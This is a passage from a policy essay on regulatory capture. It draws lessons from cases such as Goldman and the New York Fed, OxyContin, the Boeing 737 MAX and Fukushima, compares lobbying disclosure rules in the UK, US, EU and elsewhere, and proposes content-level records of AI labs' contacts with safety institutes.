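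In a taped meeting between Segarra, Silva and his deputy, all of whom worked for the New York Fed, Silva asks, "Why can't we just say they have basic pieces of a policy," and suggests adding that Goldman must dramatically improve it. No meeting log would have revealed Silva's suggestion. The examiners worked in Goldman's building, and Segarra had records of at least 15 meetings about the conflicts policy, which on paper would look like diligent supervision. A testing institute could soften a report on a model's safeguards in the same way.

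Minutes might not have helped either, because colleagues disputed the ones Segarra wrote, and one colleague questioned whether she had heard a Goldman executive correctly. Even a recording leaves some room for argument. In ProPublica's main article, Silva tells her "You have to come off the view" that Goldman has no policy, but in its page of audio clips, *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*, the same sentence begins with "We".

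The facts are still in dispute. The New York Fed says it fired Segarra solely for her performance. Goldman cites an email in which Silva noted that the bank's code of conduct had a section on conflicts, but two compliance experts who read the code for ProPublica said it fell short of the policy Federal Reserve guidance requires. The Goldman executive in charge of conflicts had also told Segarra that the bank had no definition of a conflict. A judge threw out her lawsuit without ruling on the merits.

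The published recordings contain no request from Goldman to change the finding, so they don't show the industry action that Carpenter's standard requires. They fit cultural capture better. After the team had questioned Goldman about a deal that Silva called "legal but shady", one examiner worried that the questioning might discourage the bank from disclosing such things in future. The law already required Goldman to hand over whatever the New York Fed asked for. UK AISI has no such power over the labs, so its testers would have much more reason to worry about discouraging disclosure.

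The public could have read about this culture before the recordings came out. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to investigate confidentially why it had missed the financial crisis. He found excessive deference to banks and quoted a supervisor as saying "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked him to remove the line, and he refused. An official inquiry into the crisis published his report in 2011 among hundreds of documents, and almost nobody noticed it. The recordings had a much bigger effect, perhaps because people could hear the deference for themselves and knew which bank was involved, whereas Beim had described it in general terms.

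### A drug approval and a sealed memo

OxyContin, an opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma, went on sale in 1996 with the FDA's approval. The approval was public, and the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, later cited it in their defence, but the evidence about how the company got it came from a criminal investigation. Prosecutors preparing a case against Purdue in 2006 found "significant impropriety" in how the FDA's reviewer, Curtis Wright, handled the application, according to The New Yorker's *Purdue Pharma and the Sackler Family's Plan to Keep Its Billions*. Wright left the FDA for another drug company shortly after the approval. In 1998 he joined Purdue on a first-year package of at least $379,000, roughly three times his previous salary, Bustle reports, citing the prosecutors' memo.

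Posner (2020), in *2006 Dept of Justice memo that recommended CRIMINAL charges against PURDUE PHARMA*, reported the unsealing of a six-page memo from October 2006 that recommended felony charges against Purdue's top executives. By the time the memo was unsealed, OxyContin had been on the market for 24 years.

A meeting log would have shown Purdue's staff dealing with Wright, but any company seeking approval for a drug has to deal with its reviewer. A record of his later jobs would have been more suggestive, but only if it continued past the first one, because he did not go straight to Purdue. His job there doesn't by itself prove a bargain. Impropriety in the review doesn't prove that an honest reviewer would have rejected the drug or insisted on a stricter label, although it is a strong reason to investigate.

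Company papers have also revealed that the consulting firm McKinsey advised the opioid maker Purdue and the FDA in the same years, which a list of meetings between the FDA and drug makers would not show. UCSF Industry Documents Library's *McKinsey Simultaneous Work for Opioid Manufacturers* (2024) collects documents about the firm. In a 2014 email to Purdue's chief executive, a senior McKinsey partner advertised the firm's work for federal regulators and the value of "who we know and what we know". The email was a sales pitch, so it may overstate what McKinsey could deliver, but it shows that a company can seek influence over a public body through a contractor already working there, without holding a meeting of its own.

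### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the plane's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017, and the public already knew that the agency let Boeing employees do part of the certification work on its behalf.

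The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation and draws on about 600,000 pages of records, two dozen official interviews and accounts from numerous whistleblowers. A 2013 email showed that a Boeing employee who represented the FAA had agreed to the company's plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which was meant to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. Boeing also withheld a simulator test in which its own pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay he found "catastrophic". Federal guidelines are based on pilots reacting within four seconds, but no rule required Boeing to share the result.

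A log of meetings between Boeing and the FAA could not have exposed either fact, because the 2013 exchange took place inside Boeing and the test result never reached the agency. It is also unclear whether either fact shows capture, since a regulator that a company has deceived has not necessarily given in to it. Stronger evidence comes from career FAA officials, who documented several other cases in which the agency's experts judged a Boeing design unsafe or in breach of the rules and managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing". These cases come close to meeting Carpenter's whole standard, because passenger safety defines the public interest, the experts' findings record the agency's position before the shift, and the company asked for the change.

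A draft internal survey suggested the problem went beyond a few managers. Among the FAA safety staff who responded, 49% believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason why colleagues didn't report them. Such a survey cannot show what Boeing did, but an AI safety institute could run one every year without a lab's cooperation.

The committee's report, written by Democratic staff, calls the FAA's failings "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. They may have been right, since the rules let a company withhold a catastrophic test result.

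### The Fukushima inquiry

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused a nuclear accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Japanese utility TEPCO. Four commissions investigated, partly because each sponsor distrusted the others. They mostly agreed that regulatory oversight had been weak, though TEPCO's own report differed on some points. Their agreement is some evidence of weak oversight, since the investigators had expected one another to be biased.

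Japan's parliamentary commission on the Fukushima accident reached the strongest conclusion. After 900 hours of hearings, it found that the relationship between TEPCO and NISA, the nuclear regulator, amounted to regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. In its summary, which beSpacific's *Report* reproduces in part, the commission blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO" and traced it to the way these organisations worked more than to the competence of any individual. TEPCO had failed to take preventive measures, and the regulators had gone along with that. The commission found that they had either deliberately postponed safety measures or made decisions in their own organisations' interest, as quoted in Mother Jones' *Fukushima a "Manmade" Nuclear Betrayal* (2012).

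A postponed measure is especially hard to find in routine disclosures. Outsiders could compare the texts of the Volcker Rule and the inhaler rule with earlier ones, but a regulator that keeps postponing a requirement for a higher sea wall publishes no text to compare. In the sea wall case, a log might have shown years of meetings about safety, which would probably have reassured a reader. The equivalent at an AI safety institute would be testers discussing a dangerous ability with a lab for years without ever testing for it.

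### Two cases from AI policy

No comparable inquiry has examined an AI safety institute, and the nearest cases concern the European Union's AI law. In June 2023 Time magazine published lobbying papers obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was then publicly calling for governments to regulate AI. In one paper, from September 2022, OpenAI argued to European officials that GPT-3, its general-purpose language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, the category that faces the law's heaviest duties. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk.

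The document showed what OpenAI wanted from the AI Act, while a meeting log would have shown only that it had talked to officials about the law, which would have surprised nobody. The document doesn't show that OpenAI caused the outcome, because other large companies wanted much the same thing and the Parliament added separate duties for the makers of such models. It is also debatable whether the outcome harmed the public, since one can reasonably think, as OpenAI argued, that the risk depends on how people use a model.

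The second case concerns the code of practice that tells makers of general-purpose models how they can comply with the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying in Brussels, criticised the drafting process in *Coded for privileged access* (2025), written with the German group LobbyControl. Independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand people took part. According to the report, model makers had their own workshops with these experts, while civil society groups had far less opportunity to press their case. Krawiec found the same kind of unequal access, but here the organisers had built it into the process. There was a plausible reason for it, since the code would bind the companies and nobody else knew as much about their models.

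Successive drafts of the code were public, so outsiders could see how the text changed. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks companies had to assess to a list of risks they could consider. Critics blamed industry pressure, but testing that claim would require knowing which company asked for the change and why the drafters accepted it. Meta refused to sign the final code in July 2025, which suggests that the companies did not get everything they wanted, though a company can weaken a text and still object to it.

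### How much each kind of record proved

The table applies Carpenter's three-part standard to the records in these cases.

| Record | Case | Public interest | Shift towards industry | Deliberate industry action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting logs | Volcker Rule | Not tested | Not shown | Contact shown, aims only sometimes |
| Logs, lobbying papers and two versions of a text | White House review | Not tested | Change shown, direction only in examples | Shown where a written request survives |
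| Visitor logs and share prices | White House visits | Not tested | Some sign of favourable treatment | Contact shown, aims unknown |
| Secret recordings | New York Fed and Goldman Sachs | Federal Reserve guidance | Attempt shown | Not shown |
| Prosecutors' memo | OxyContin | Drug safety | Improper review alleged, effect uncertain | Later job shown, bargain unproven |
| Company records, interviews and whistleblowers | Boeing | Passenger safety | Shown where managers overruled experts | Shown, according to the committee |
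| Public hearings | Fukushima | Nuclear safety | Shown as postponed measures | Shown, according to the commission |
| Freedom of information release | OpenAI and the AI Act | Disputed | Outcome matched the request, cause unproven | Shown |
| Campaigners' report and public drafts | EU code of practice | Disputed | Change shown, cause unproven | Access shown, link to the change unproven |

Only the Boeing and Fukushima investigations came close to establishing all three parts, and both depended on records or testimony that investigators gathered after a disaster. The records that governments routinely publish showed contact most clearly and the reasons for a change least clearly. The White House review is the most useful exception. Its routine disclosures sometimes include a written request together with the text before and after the change, so outsiders can see them without a disaster or a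 leak.

### The cases that are missing

This list is a poor sample of capture, because somebody had to find each case. The Boeing and Fukushima inquiries followed disasters, and the OxyContin memo came out of a criminal investigation into a drug that was killing people. Influence that made a regulator slightly slower or a report slightly vaguer would rarely attract an investigator with the power to demand 600,000 pages. Cases that left no record are missing too. If Segarra had not bought a recorder, the public would have had only her word against Silva's. Where examiners already share a bank's view of what is worth examining, there may be no awkward conversation to record.

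The sample is also biased in the opposite direction. After a disaster, investigators search for failures and usually find some. Managers at a healthy regulator must sometimes overrule their experts after a company complains, since experts make mistakes, but it is hard to know how often because nobody has read as many internal records about an aircraft that never crashed.

The record also leaves out capture that disclosure prevented, so the number of scandals a rule produces is a misleading measure of how well it works. Suppose that labs would make 40 improper requests to an institute over ten years if nobody published anything, and that one in ten would eventually come out, so the public would learn of four. Now suppose that a disclosure rule deters 30 of the requests and doubles the chance of discovering each of the other ten. The public would then learn of only two. Someone counting scandals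 would think the rule had made exposure rarer, although improper requests had fallen by three quarters.

Meeting logs may still be useful even though none exposed any of these cases. They might have discouraged some companies from asking for meetings, and journalists can use them to decide which documents to request. But the little evidence on deterrence is discouraging. When the Dodd-Frank logs were new, the Los Angeles Times' *Financial reform law offers look at lobbyists' efforts to shape it* reported that they had attracted little public notice and did not seem to have influenced the drafting of rules. Elisse Walter, an SEC commissioner, saw no difference between the recent meetings and earlier ones. However, she could speak only for the meetings that took place, and would not have known about any that bankers had decided not to request.

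## What the UK, the US and the EU now publish about contact with AI labs

The UK, the US and the EU do not require the people who test AI models to publish their contacts with labs. Their disclosure rules apply to ministers, senior managers and professional lobbyists, but an AI safety institute's daily business with a lab is handled by staff several ranks lower. The rules also differ considerably in how much they reveal about the people they cover and how long the public has to wait for the information.

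### Who has to disclose what

Every British government department publishes a quarterly return of the meetings that its ministers, permanent secretaries (the civil servants who run departments) and directors general (one rank below) held with outside organisations. Each entry names the organisation and briefly gives the purpose of the meeting. The returns come out late. *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026), published by the anti-corruption group Transparency International UK on 12 November, used data on UK ministers that ended in late June, so it left out meetings held as long as four months earlier, in early July.

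Anyone looking for contact with UK AISI also has to work out which department's returns to read. The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government abolished the department. The UK government's *machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) describes how its functions were divided among other departments. AI policy and "engagement with the AI Security Institute" went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). That wording leaves some doubt about whether the institute itself moved or only responsibility for dealing with it. The Cabinet Office's returns are the best place to start, but the new business department's are worth checking too, because Narayan, the AI minister, holds a joint post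 in both, as Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reports. Neither department has to list the testers' meetings, and the head of the institute's meetings would have to be listed only if that person ranked as a director general.

The UK's statutory lobbying register adds very little because it leaves out a lab's own policy staff. It lists the clients of consultants who contact ministers or permanent secretaries, but not whom the consultants contacted or why. Transparency International UK found that at most 4% of the organisations in departmental releases were on the register. McKay and Wozniak's older comparison gave almost the same figure.

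In the United States the duty falls on lobbyists and the organisations that employ them. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, they report every quarter, within 20 days of its end, on the issues they lobbied about, the agencies and houses of Congress they contacted, and roughly how much they spent or earned. They don't have to name the officials or give the dates. A contact counts as lobbying only if the person at the other end is a "covered official". In Congress, that means members and their staff. In the executive branch, it means:

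- the president, the vice president and everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President;
- officials on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for cabinet secretaries, heads of agencies and their senior deputies;
- political appointees in confidential or policymaking jobs;
- generals and admirals.

An ordinary evaluator at CAISSI is none of these, so a lab lobbyist's calls to one don't count as lobbying contacts. The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent body, does rank high enough, and ABC News reported in November that the head of NIST was also CAISSI's acting director. The US has no general equivalent of the British returns, in which officials publish their own meetings.

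The European Commission has the strongest rules of the three. Two decisions it adopted in December 2024 took effect in January 2025. One covers commissioners and their personal advisers, and the other covers Commission managers from heads of unit upwards. The previous rules didn't cover managers below director-general. Both groups may meet only lobbyists who have signed up to the EU's Transparency Register. They must publish the date, organisation and subject of each meeting within two weeks, and the decisions added a duty to publish minutes.

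Unit managers in the EU AI Office must disclose contacts with labs, while managers at UK AISI and CAISI have no such duty. The EU rule does not cover the specialists in those units. The Commission can also withhold details to protect an investigation or sensitive business information, and the rules exclude spontaneous encounters and contacts that belong to a formal administrative procedure. An evaluation of a model under the AI Act is probably such a procedure. If so, the best disclosure rules in the three jurisdictions do not cover contacts during an evaluation, which is about when a lab has most reason to pressure officials.

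Freedom of information laws in all three places cover the testers' emails and notes, because the laws apply to documents regardless of the writer's rank. But they only provide access to records that exist, and only when someone requests them.

| Rule | Who discloses | What the public sees | How soon | Covers an institute's testers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK departmental releases | Departments, for ministers, permanent secretaries and directors general | Organisation, date, a few words on purpose | Quarterly, several months late | No |
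| UK lobbying register | Consultant lobbyists | Names of clients | Quarterly | No |
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Lobbyists and their employers | Issues, agencies contacted, approximate sums | 20 days after each quarter | No, unless they work in the Executive Office of the President |
| European Commission decisions of December 2024 | Commissioners, their advisers and managers | Organisation, date, subject, minutes | Two weeks | Managers only |
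| Freedom of information laws | The public body, when somebody asks | Existing documents, less exemptions | Three to four weeks at best | Yes |

### A phone call before a report

A lab's head of policy might call an evaluator a week before the institute publishes a report on the lab's new model. She might want to point out that the testers used an outdated version of a safeguard, or she might want the word "serious" removed from the summary.

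The UK's routine records would not reveal the call, because the evaluator is too junior to appear in the departmental release and the caller is not a consultant. A journalist could request any record of the call, and the institute would have 20 working days to reply. Even if the journalist asked on the day the report came out, the answer might not arrive until 8 December, and it would be useful only if the evaluator had written something down. The journalist would also need a reason to suspect that the call had happened.

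The same call to CAISI would not count as lobbying, so the lab could leave it out of the filing due on 20 January. In Brussels, the Commission's rules would not cover the call, because they exclude both unplanned conversations and conversations with staff below management rank.

Going to the evaluator's superiors changes what is published, but only if the policy head arranges a proper meeting. If she sees the British AI minister on 3 November, an entry with her company's name and something like "to discuss AI" should appear in 2027. If she sees the US commerce secretary, the lab's January filing might show that it contacted the Commerce Department about AI testing at some point between October and December. If she sees the head of a unit in the AI Office about a policy matter, the meeting and its minutes should be online by 17 November, a week after the report. Of these records, only the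 minutes might show whether she mentioned the report, and their level of detail depends on who writes them.

### What the British returns can and cannot show

British records have at least allowed outsiders to measure the growth of AI lobbying. Transparency International UK searched official data for AI-related meetings with UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament. It found 42 in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025.

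Some of that growth was bound to happen, because ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and the first year in the comparison was practically the last in which ministers could ignore AI. The count covers any engagement related to AI, so it is a poor measure of contact with the labs in particular. It also depends on how officials describe a meeting, since a search for AI would miss a visit from the head of a lab if the entry called it an introductory meeting. Transparency International UK thinks the true figure is almost certainly higher, and that seems right, though nobody can say by how much.

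The Scottish part of the data is smaller but more informative. In 63% of the 103 AI-related meetings since 2022, someone argued for more use of AI or more of the infrastructure it needs, such as data centres. Another 9% covered the risks, and the rest were neutral. The meetings can be classified this way because Scottish law requires lobbyists to report the purpose of their lobbying. A Westminster entry that reads "to discuss AI" could not be classified.

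The Scottish percentages show what people argued for but not what they got. A discussion of risk also may not come from a critic of the industry, since labs talk about the risks of AI too. Under the Scottish rules, a lobbyist has to declare a video call with a minister, but not if the camera is off. Declarations are due only every six months, which is a long time compared with the life of an AI model.

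Another British group, Spotlight on Corruption, investigated who had access to government while it developed its policy on AI data centres. The group sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 government agencies over 12 months, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. It also searched the transparency returns of 11 departments. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) concludes that 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers and senior officials met 137 businesses, two community groups and no environmental organisations. Ministers met both community groups only after choosing their areas as sites.

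This is good evidence of unequal access, as was Krawiec's count of meetings about the Volcker Rule. A government spokesperson replied that ministers meet the companies to make sure that data centres bring jobs and benefits to the places that host them. That is a reasonable purpose, but the returns don't show whether it was why they met.

The returns are also poor evidence of whether a group had any contact at all. The science and technology department told the news site Novara Media that it had engaged with environmental organisations through channels such as correspondence and conferences. Smoke (2026) reports in *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres* that when the site asked which ones, the department said the site would need to submit a freedom of information request. The department then refused two such requests, saying that just finding out whether it held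 the information would take more than the legal limit of 24 hours' work. None of the relevant returns mentioned an environmental group. Smoke also wrote to 20 large environmental organisations, and all nine that answered said nobody had consulted them.

Smoke treats this as evidence that the claim was untrue. It does look bad, but 11 organisations did not reply, and the returns don't cover letters or chats at conferences. An honest department could therefore have produced the same returns as a dishonest one. Lack of disclosure can protect a guilty public body, but it can also hurt an innocent one. If a newspaper accused UK AISI of softening a report after a call from a lab, the institute would have no published record to defend itself with.

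The refusals suggest that a request under these laws for everything an institute holds on a subject will often exceed the cost limit. A request for messages between two named people in one week is much harder to refuse on cost, but only someone who already suspects those two people would know to make it.

### Contacts that went unrecorded in 2026

British special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers, don't have to declare meetings with lobbyists, so contact with technology companies can go unpublished even at the top of government. In May 2026 the Guardian reported that Varun Chandra, the prime minister's chief business adviser, had held 16 undisclosed meetings with large American technology companies. According to Eastern Eye, he met Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. The subjects included AI regulation and approvals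 for data centres. Documents released under freedom of information law also show that Chandra offered to help the head of Oracle's British business meet the prime minister.

Nobody broke a disclosure rule by leaving these meetings out, and meeting businesses is part of a business adviser's job. But a company can discuss regulation with an adviser the prime minister listens to and leave less of a public record than if it had met a junior minister.

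The exemption for advisers applies to Jade Leung, who was UK AISI's chief technology officer when she became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, Spotlight on Corruption's report says that many meetings about data centres went undisclosed because Leung, a special adviser, led the policy. Someone in her position can influence both what the institute tests and what the prime minister hears about the results, and neither job requires publishing meetings with labs.

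Ministers also don't have to report contact by WhatsApp, email or impromptu phone call. In November the Guardian revealed that Palantir, an American data company, had used WhatsApp to lobby Zubir Ahmed, then a health minister, about applying its software to family doctors' records. Transparency International UK points out that the exchange became public only because a campaign group requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. A phone call might have left no record, but the messages preserve what Palantir asked for, which makes them more informative than a meeting log would have been.

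A government can also delete entries it has published. In June 2025 Shabana Mahmood, then justice secretary, met the former prime minister Tony Blair. His think tank promotes the use of technology in public services and has received hundreds of millions of pounds from Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle. The Ministry of Justice listed the meeting as "stakeholder engagement". Corderoy and Geoghegan asked what the two had discussed, as they report in *Government deletes record of Tony Blair meeting after Democracy for Sale questions* (2026). The ministry replied that the meeting had been party-political and that it held no records of it. It deleted the entry several days after they asked the government for comment, and said it had done so to correct the record.

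That may be true, since ministers don't have to declare party-political meetings. The discussion may also have had nothing to do with technology, although a month later a ministry press release about using AI to prevent violence in prisons quoted Blair's institute. Outsiders can't judge, because the classification that removed the entry also explains why no civil servant took notes. Corderoy and Geoghegan found similar problems with two more Blair meetings. The Foreign Office left one, about Gaza, off its register by what it called an administrative error. The other is still registered as a discussion of the Middle East, although the Foreign Office now calls it political.

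If a department can edit its register without telling anyone, it can do so after a journalist asks an awkward question. Keeping every old version online, with a dated reason for each change, would take almost no effort and would remove most of the suspicion.

### Why ministers' meetings are the wrong place to look

Almost all of this evidence concerns ministers and the people around them, who decide an institute's budget, legal powers and leadership. A lab that wanted a weaker institute could sensibly start with them, so the ministerial returns are worth reading. But ministers also meet technology companies about investment, tax, copyright, health records and planning permission. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 90 ministerial meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft between July and December 2024. The returns would not show whether any of those meetings included a complaint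 about a test.

Staff whom the rules don't cover make most of the decisions about which tests to run and how to word the findings. A clean ministerial record is therefore almost no evidence that an institute's reports are sound. If half of all institutes had softened a finding at a lab's request, and every request had gone to the testing team, the ministers' returns would not show which institutes had done it.

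Tightening the rules for ministers alone could make the records less informative, because a company that wants to avoid attention would have more reason to take its request to an official whose meetings nobody publishes. There is no evidence that AI labs do this, but d'Este and colleagues found unregistered former officials at American lobbying firms, which suggests that people notice where a threshold lies.

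Extending the British returns to every tester would not be enough either, since testers and labs talk throughout a test anyway. The returns would also have to record what the lab asked for.

### How the American institute went quiet

In the United States, the public has lost much of the information it would need to check for capture. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The next month, officials told the centre to stop publishing its reports on AI models while the government carried out the president's new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, names the national cyber director,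 Sean Cairncross, among those who gave the instruction. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

At the end of June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd praised its work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese rival of the American labs. For detecting capture, though, reports on American models would be the most valuable, because the American labs have a relationship to protect. By November the centre had still not resumed publication.

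The White House meanwhile took closer control of the centre. In about April, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The informal reporting line that two former officials described to the Associated Press in November is consistent with this closer control. Some people told the same reporter that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

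None of this is evidence that the labs have captured CAISI, since no public document shows that a lab asked it to stop publishing. But without published findings, nobody can compare a draft with the final text or notice that a test in one report is missing from the next.

As a side effect, the planned move would bring a lab's lobbying of the three transferred staff under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, because everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President is a covered official. Lobbying of their former colleagues at the Commerce Department would still not count. Even for the transferred staff, the lab's filing would name only the White House office it had contacted.

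The government has also refused to release documents about the testing framework it finished at the beginning of August. The campaign group Protect Democracy had asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, and it sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement later that month, and the group narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to produce the key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

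According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a letter that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. They include the seven-page framework and a seven-page draft executive order. The government cites national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of internal advice. Some of this is plausible, because a document that explains how the government judges a model's hacking ability could help an attacker. It is harder to believe that not one sentence of a voluntary framework for private companies is safe to publish, but Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the matter.

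The other 28 records are messages that officials sent to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September about which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release, a decision worth a lot of money to the companies chosen. The public knows about the messages because an agency that withholds documents in such a lawsuit usually has to give the court an index describing each one. No American lobbying return would have disclosed them. The index doesn't show which labs received the messages or what the labs had asked for.

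## Recording what a lab asked for and what the institute did

To judge a contact between a lab and an institute, an outsider needs to know what the lab wanted, what reasons it gave and what the institute then did. Content-level disclosure means publishing all three, not just the fact that the two sides talked. The UK, the US and the EU don't require it for tests of AI models, but rules in other fields already require parts of it, which an institute could combine.

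### One call, recorded twice

Take the earlier example of a lab's head of policy who calls an evaluator a week before the institute reports on the lab's new model. The British departmental returns leave evaluators out, but if they included them, the entry for a call on 3 November might look like this:

| Date | Organisation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2026 | The lab | To discuss AI safety |

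Entries this thin are common. Transparency International UK found that descriptions of purpose in ministers' returns averaged 11 words in the second half of 2025, compared with 118 words for entries in the Scottish lobbying register. A full record of the same call might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Part of Carpenter's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | The lab's head of policy and a safety engineer; the institute's lead evaluator (all by name) | Industry action |
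| Channel | Video call, 25 minutes | Industry action |
| Who initiated it | The lab, by email the day before | Industry action |
| Decision concerned | Summary of the safeguards report due on 10 November | Shift |
| Requests | (a) Repeat the test with the current biology filter. (b) Delete "serious" from "serious weakness" | Industry action; direction of the shift |
| Reasons and documents | (a) The lab had replaced the tested filter on 20 October; change log attached. (b) The word could alarm customers | Public interest; intent |
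| Official's answer | (a) Agreed. (b) Promised a decision after the retest | Shift |
| Outcome and reason | (a) Testers broke the new filter in nine hours, against six for the old one. The report gives both times. (b) "Serious" stayed, because the new filter also failed | Shift; public interest |

The top three fields help establish the deliberate industry action that Carpenter's standard requires. A lab that calls unprompted a week before publication is probably trying to exert influence, while one that answers a tester's question may not be. Rank matters too, because chief executives rarely join calls about minor corrections. The channel is weaker evidence, useful mainly for helping a journalist or auditor work out which emails or call logs to ask for.

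The reasons help readers distinguish a correction from pressure. An outside expert could check whether the testers had used an old filter. The worry about alarming customers is unrelated to the institute's mission, so a reader could fairly ask why anybody considered it. No field in the record can define the public interest, which has to come from that mission, but requiring the institute to give a reason for each outcome gives critics something specific to dispute.

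The outcome of a request is usually known only after the contact, so someone has to update the record when the report is published. The record should also include refused requests. In this example, a reader of the full entry would learn that the lab got a retest it had good grounds to request, but was refused a softer word. The short entry could equally describe a call that led the institute to remove the word.

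### Five rules worth borrowing from

Lobbying registers do not record the arguments or data that lobbyists present in meetings, as the UN CEPA's *CEPA strategy guidance note on Lobbying registers* (2024) points out. The closest model comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecoms. It lets companies talk privately to its decision-makers about most pending rules, but they must summarize the conversation in the public file. The practice goes back to a 1977 court case about pay cable television. The judges made the FCC list its private contacts, which took 60 pages, and objected to the possibility of one record for the public and another for "those in the know".

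For decades, companies that met officials at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to file a notice only if they had presented something new. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office examined hundreds of notices. Most seemed to comply, but one omitted both the organisation and the subject, and others just referred to the company's written comments. The FCC's *Amendment of the Commission’s Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011) extended the duty to every oral presentation. The current rule, *Permit-but-disclose proceedings* (eCFR), requires the names of everyone present and a summary of all data and arguments, "not merely a listing of the subjects discussed". A summary of one or two sentences is generally too short. The company must file the notice within two business days and send a copy to the officials who attended, who can ask for corrections. It must also file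 any document it showed them.

How well companies obey disclosure rules is hard to measure. Marcus Spectrum's *Maybe This ex parte Kerfuffle Will Lead to Real Reform*, a blog post by a former FCC official, counted 14 entries on the FCC's enforcement page for 2011 and two each for 2012 and 2013. The author thinks the FCC lost interest, but a real fall in violations would produce the same numbers. A spot check in 2011 led to findings against three organisations, but we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many notices the staff checked. The FCC itself was not reassured by how few complaints it received, because people can't complain about a contact they never heard of.

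If an institute copied this rule word for word, the rule would require it to disclose almost nothing. The rule lets a party and the FCC talk without disclosing anything when the case involves no one else. This makes sense if the purpose is to let rival companies answer each other, but a test of a lab's model normally involves only the lab.

Ireland's law has the most direct requirement for lobbyists to disclose what they want. According to the Law Reform Commission's *Regulation of Lobbying Act 2015* (2015), each return must give the subject of the communications and "the results they were intended to secure". The regulator, the Standards in Public Office Commission, reviewed all of the more than 14,337 returns covered in its *Regulation of Lobbying Annual Report 2025*. Staff asked for further information 795 times, about once for every 18 returns, and got it every time. They also issued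 469 penalty notices of €200 for late returns.

This is good evidence that a regulator can prevent empty descriptions if it employs people to send them back, but weaker evidence that the register is complete. Staff rely on the media, tips and the register itself to find unreported lobbying, and the three investigations open at the start of 2025 were still open at the end. *What Ireland can teach the UK about transparency and lobbying*, by Chalmers and Aarheim, argues that the returns let people trace which decisions lobbyists are shaping. That goes too far, because a return records the result a lobbyist sought, not the result it got. For an institute, the law would also be slow and narrow. It covers mainly senior officials, exempts purely technical matters, and would give a lab until 21 January to report a call made on 3 November.

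Canada's lobbyists report every month on which officials they contacted, when, and on what topics. *Transparency Case Study*, a review of the system as it stood in 2014 by the American campaign group Sunlight Foundation, found that a substantial share of reports appeared after the deadline. The reports did not show whether a contact was a meeting, a call or an email, or which of the company's employees took part. Even such limited reports can supply the names and dates for a narrow freedom of information request. Michael Geist, a law professor, described using the register to follow film industry lobbyists from office to office and then requesting the documents about those meetings.

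Since March 2024, Germany has required lobbyists on its federal register to name the bills and other government plans they want to influence, and to upload their main position papers and expert reports. Spotlight on Corruption wants British lobbyists to name the specific law, policy or regulation too. Position papers are the best material for tracing text because they preserve the lobbyist's own wording. But the lobbyist decides which papers are important enough to upload, and an email asking an institute to delete one word would be unlikely to qualify.

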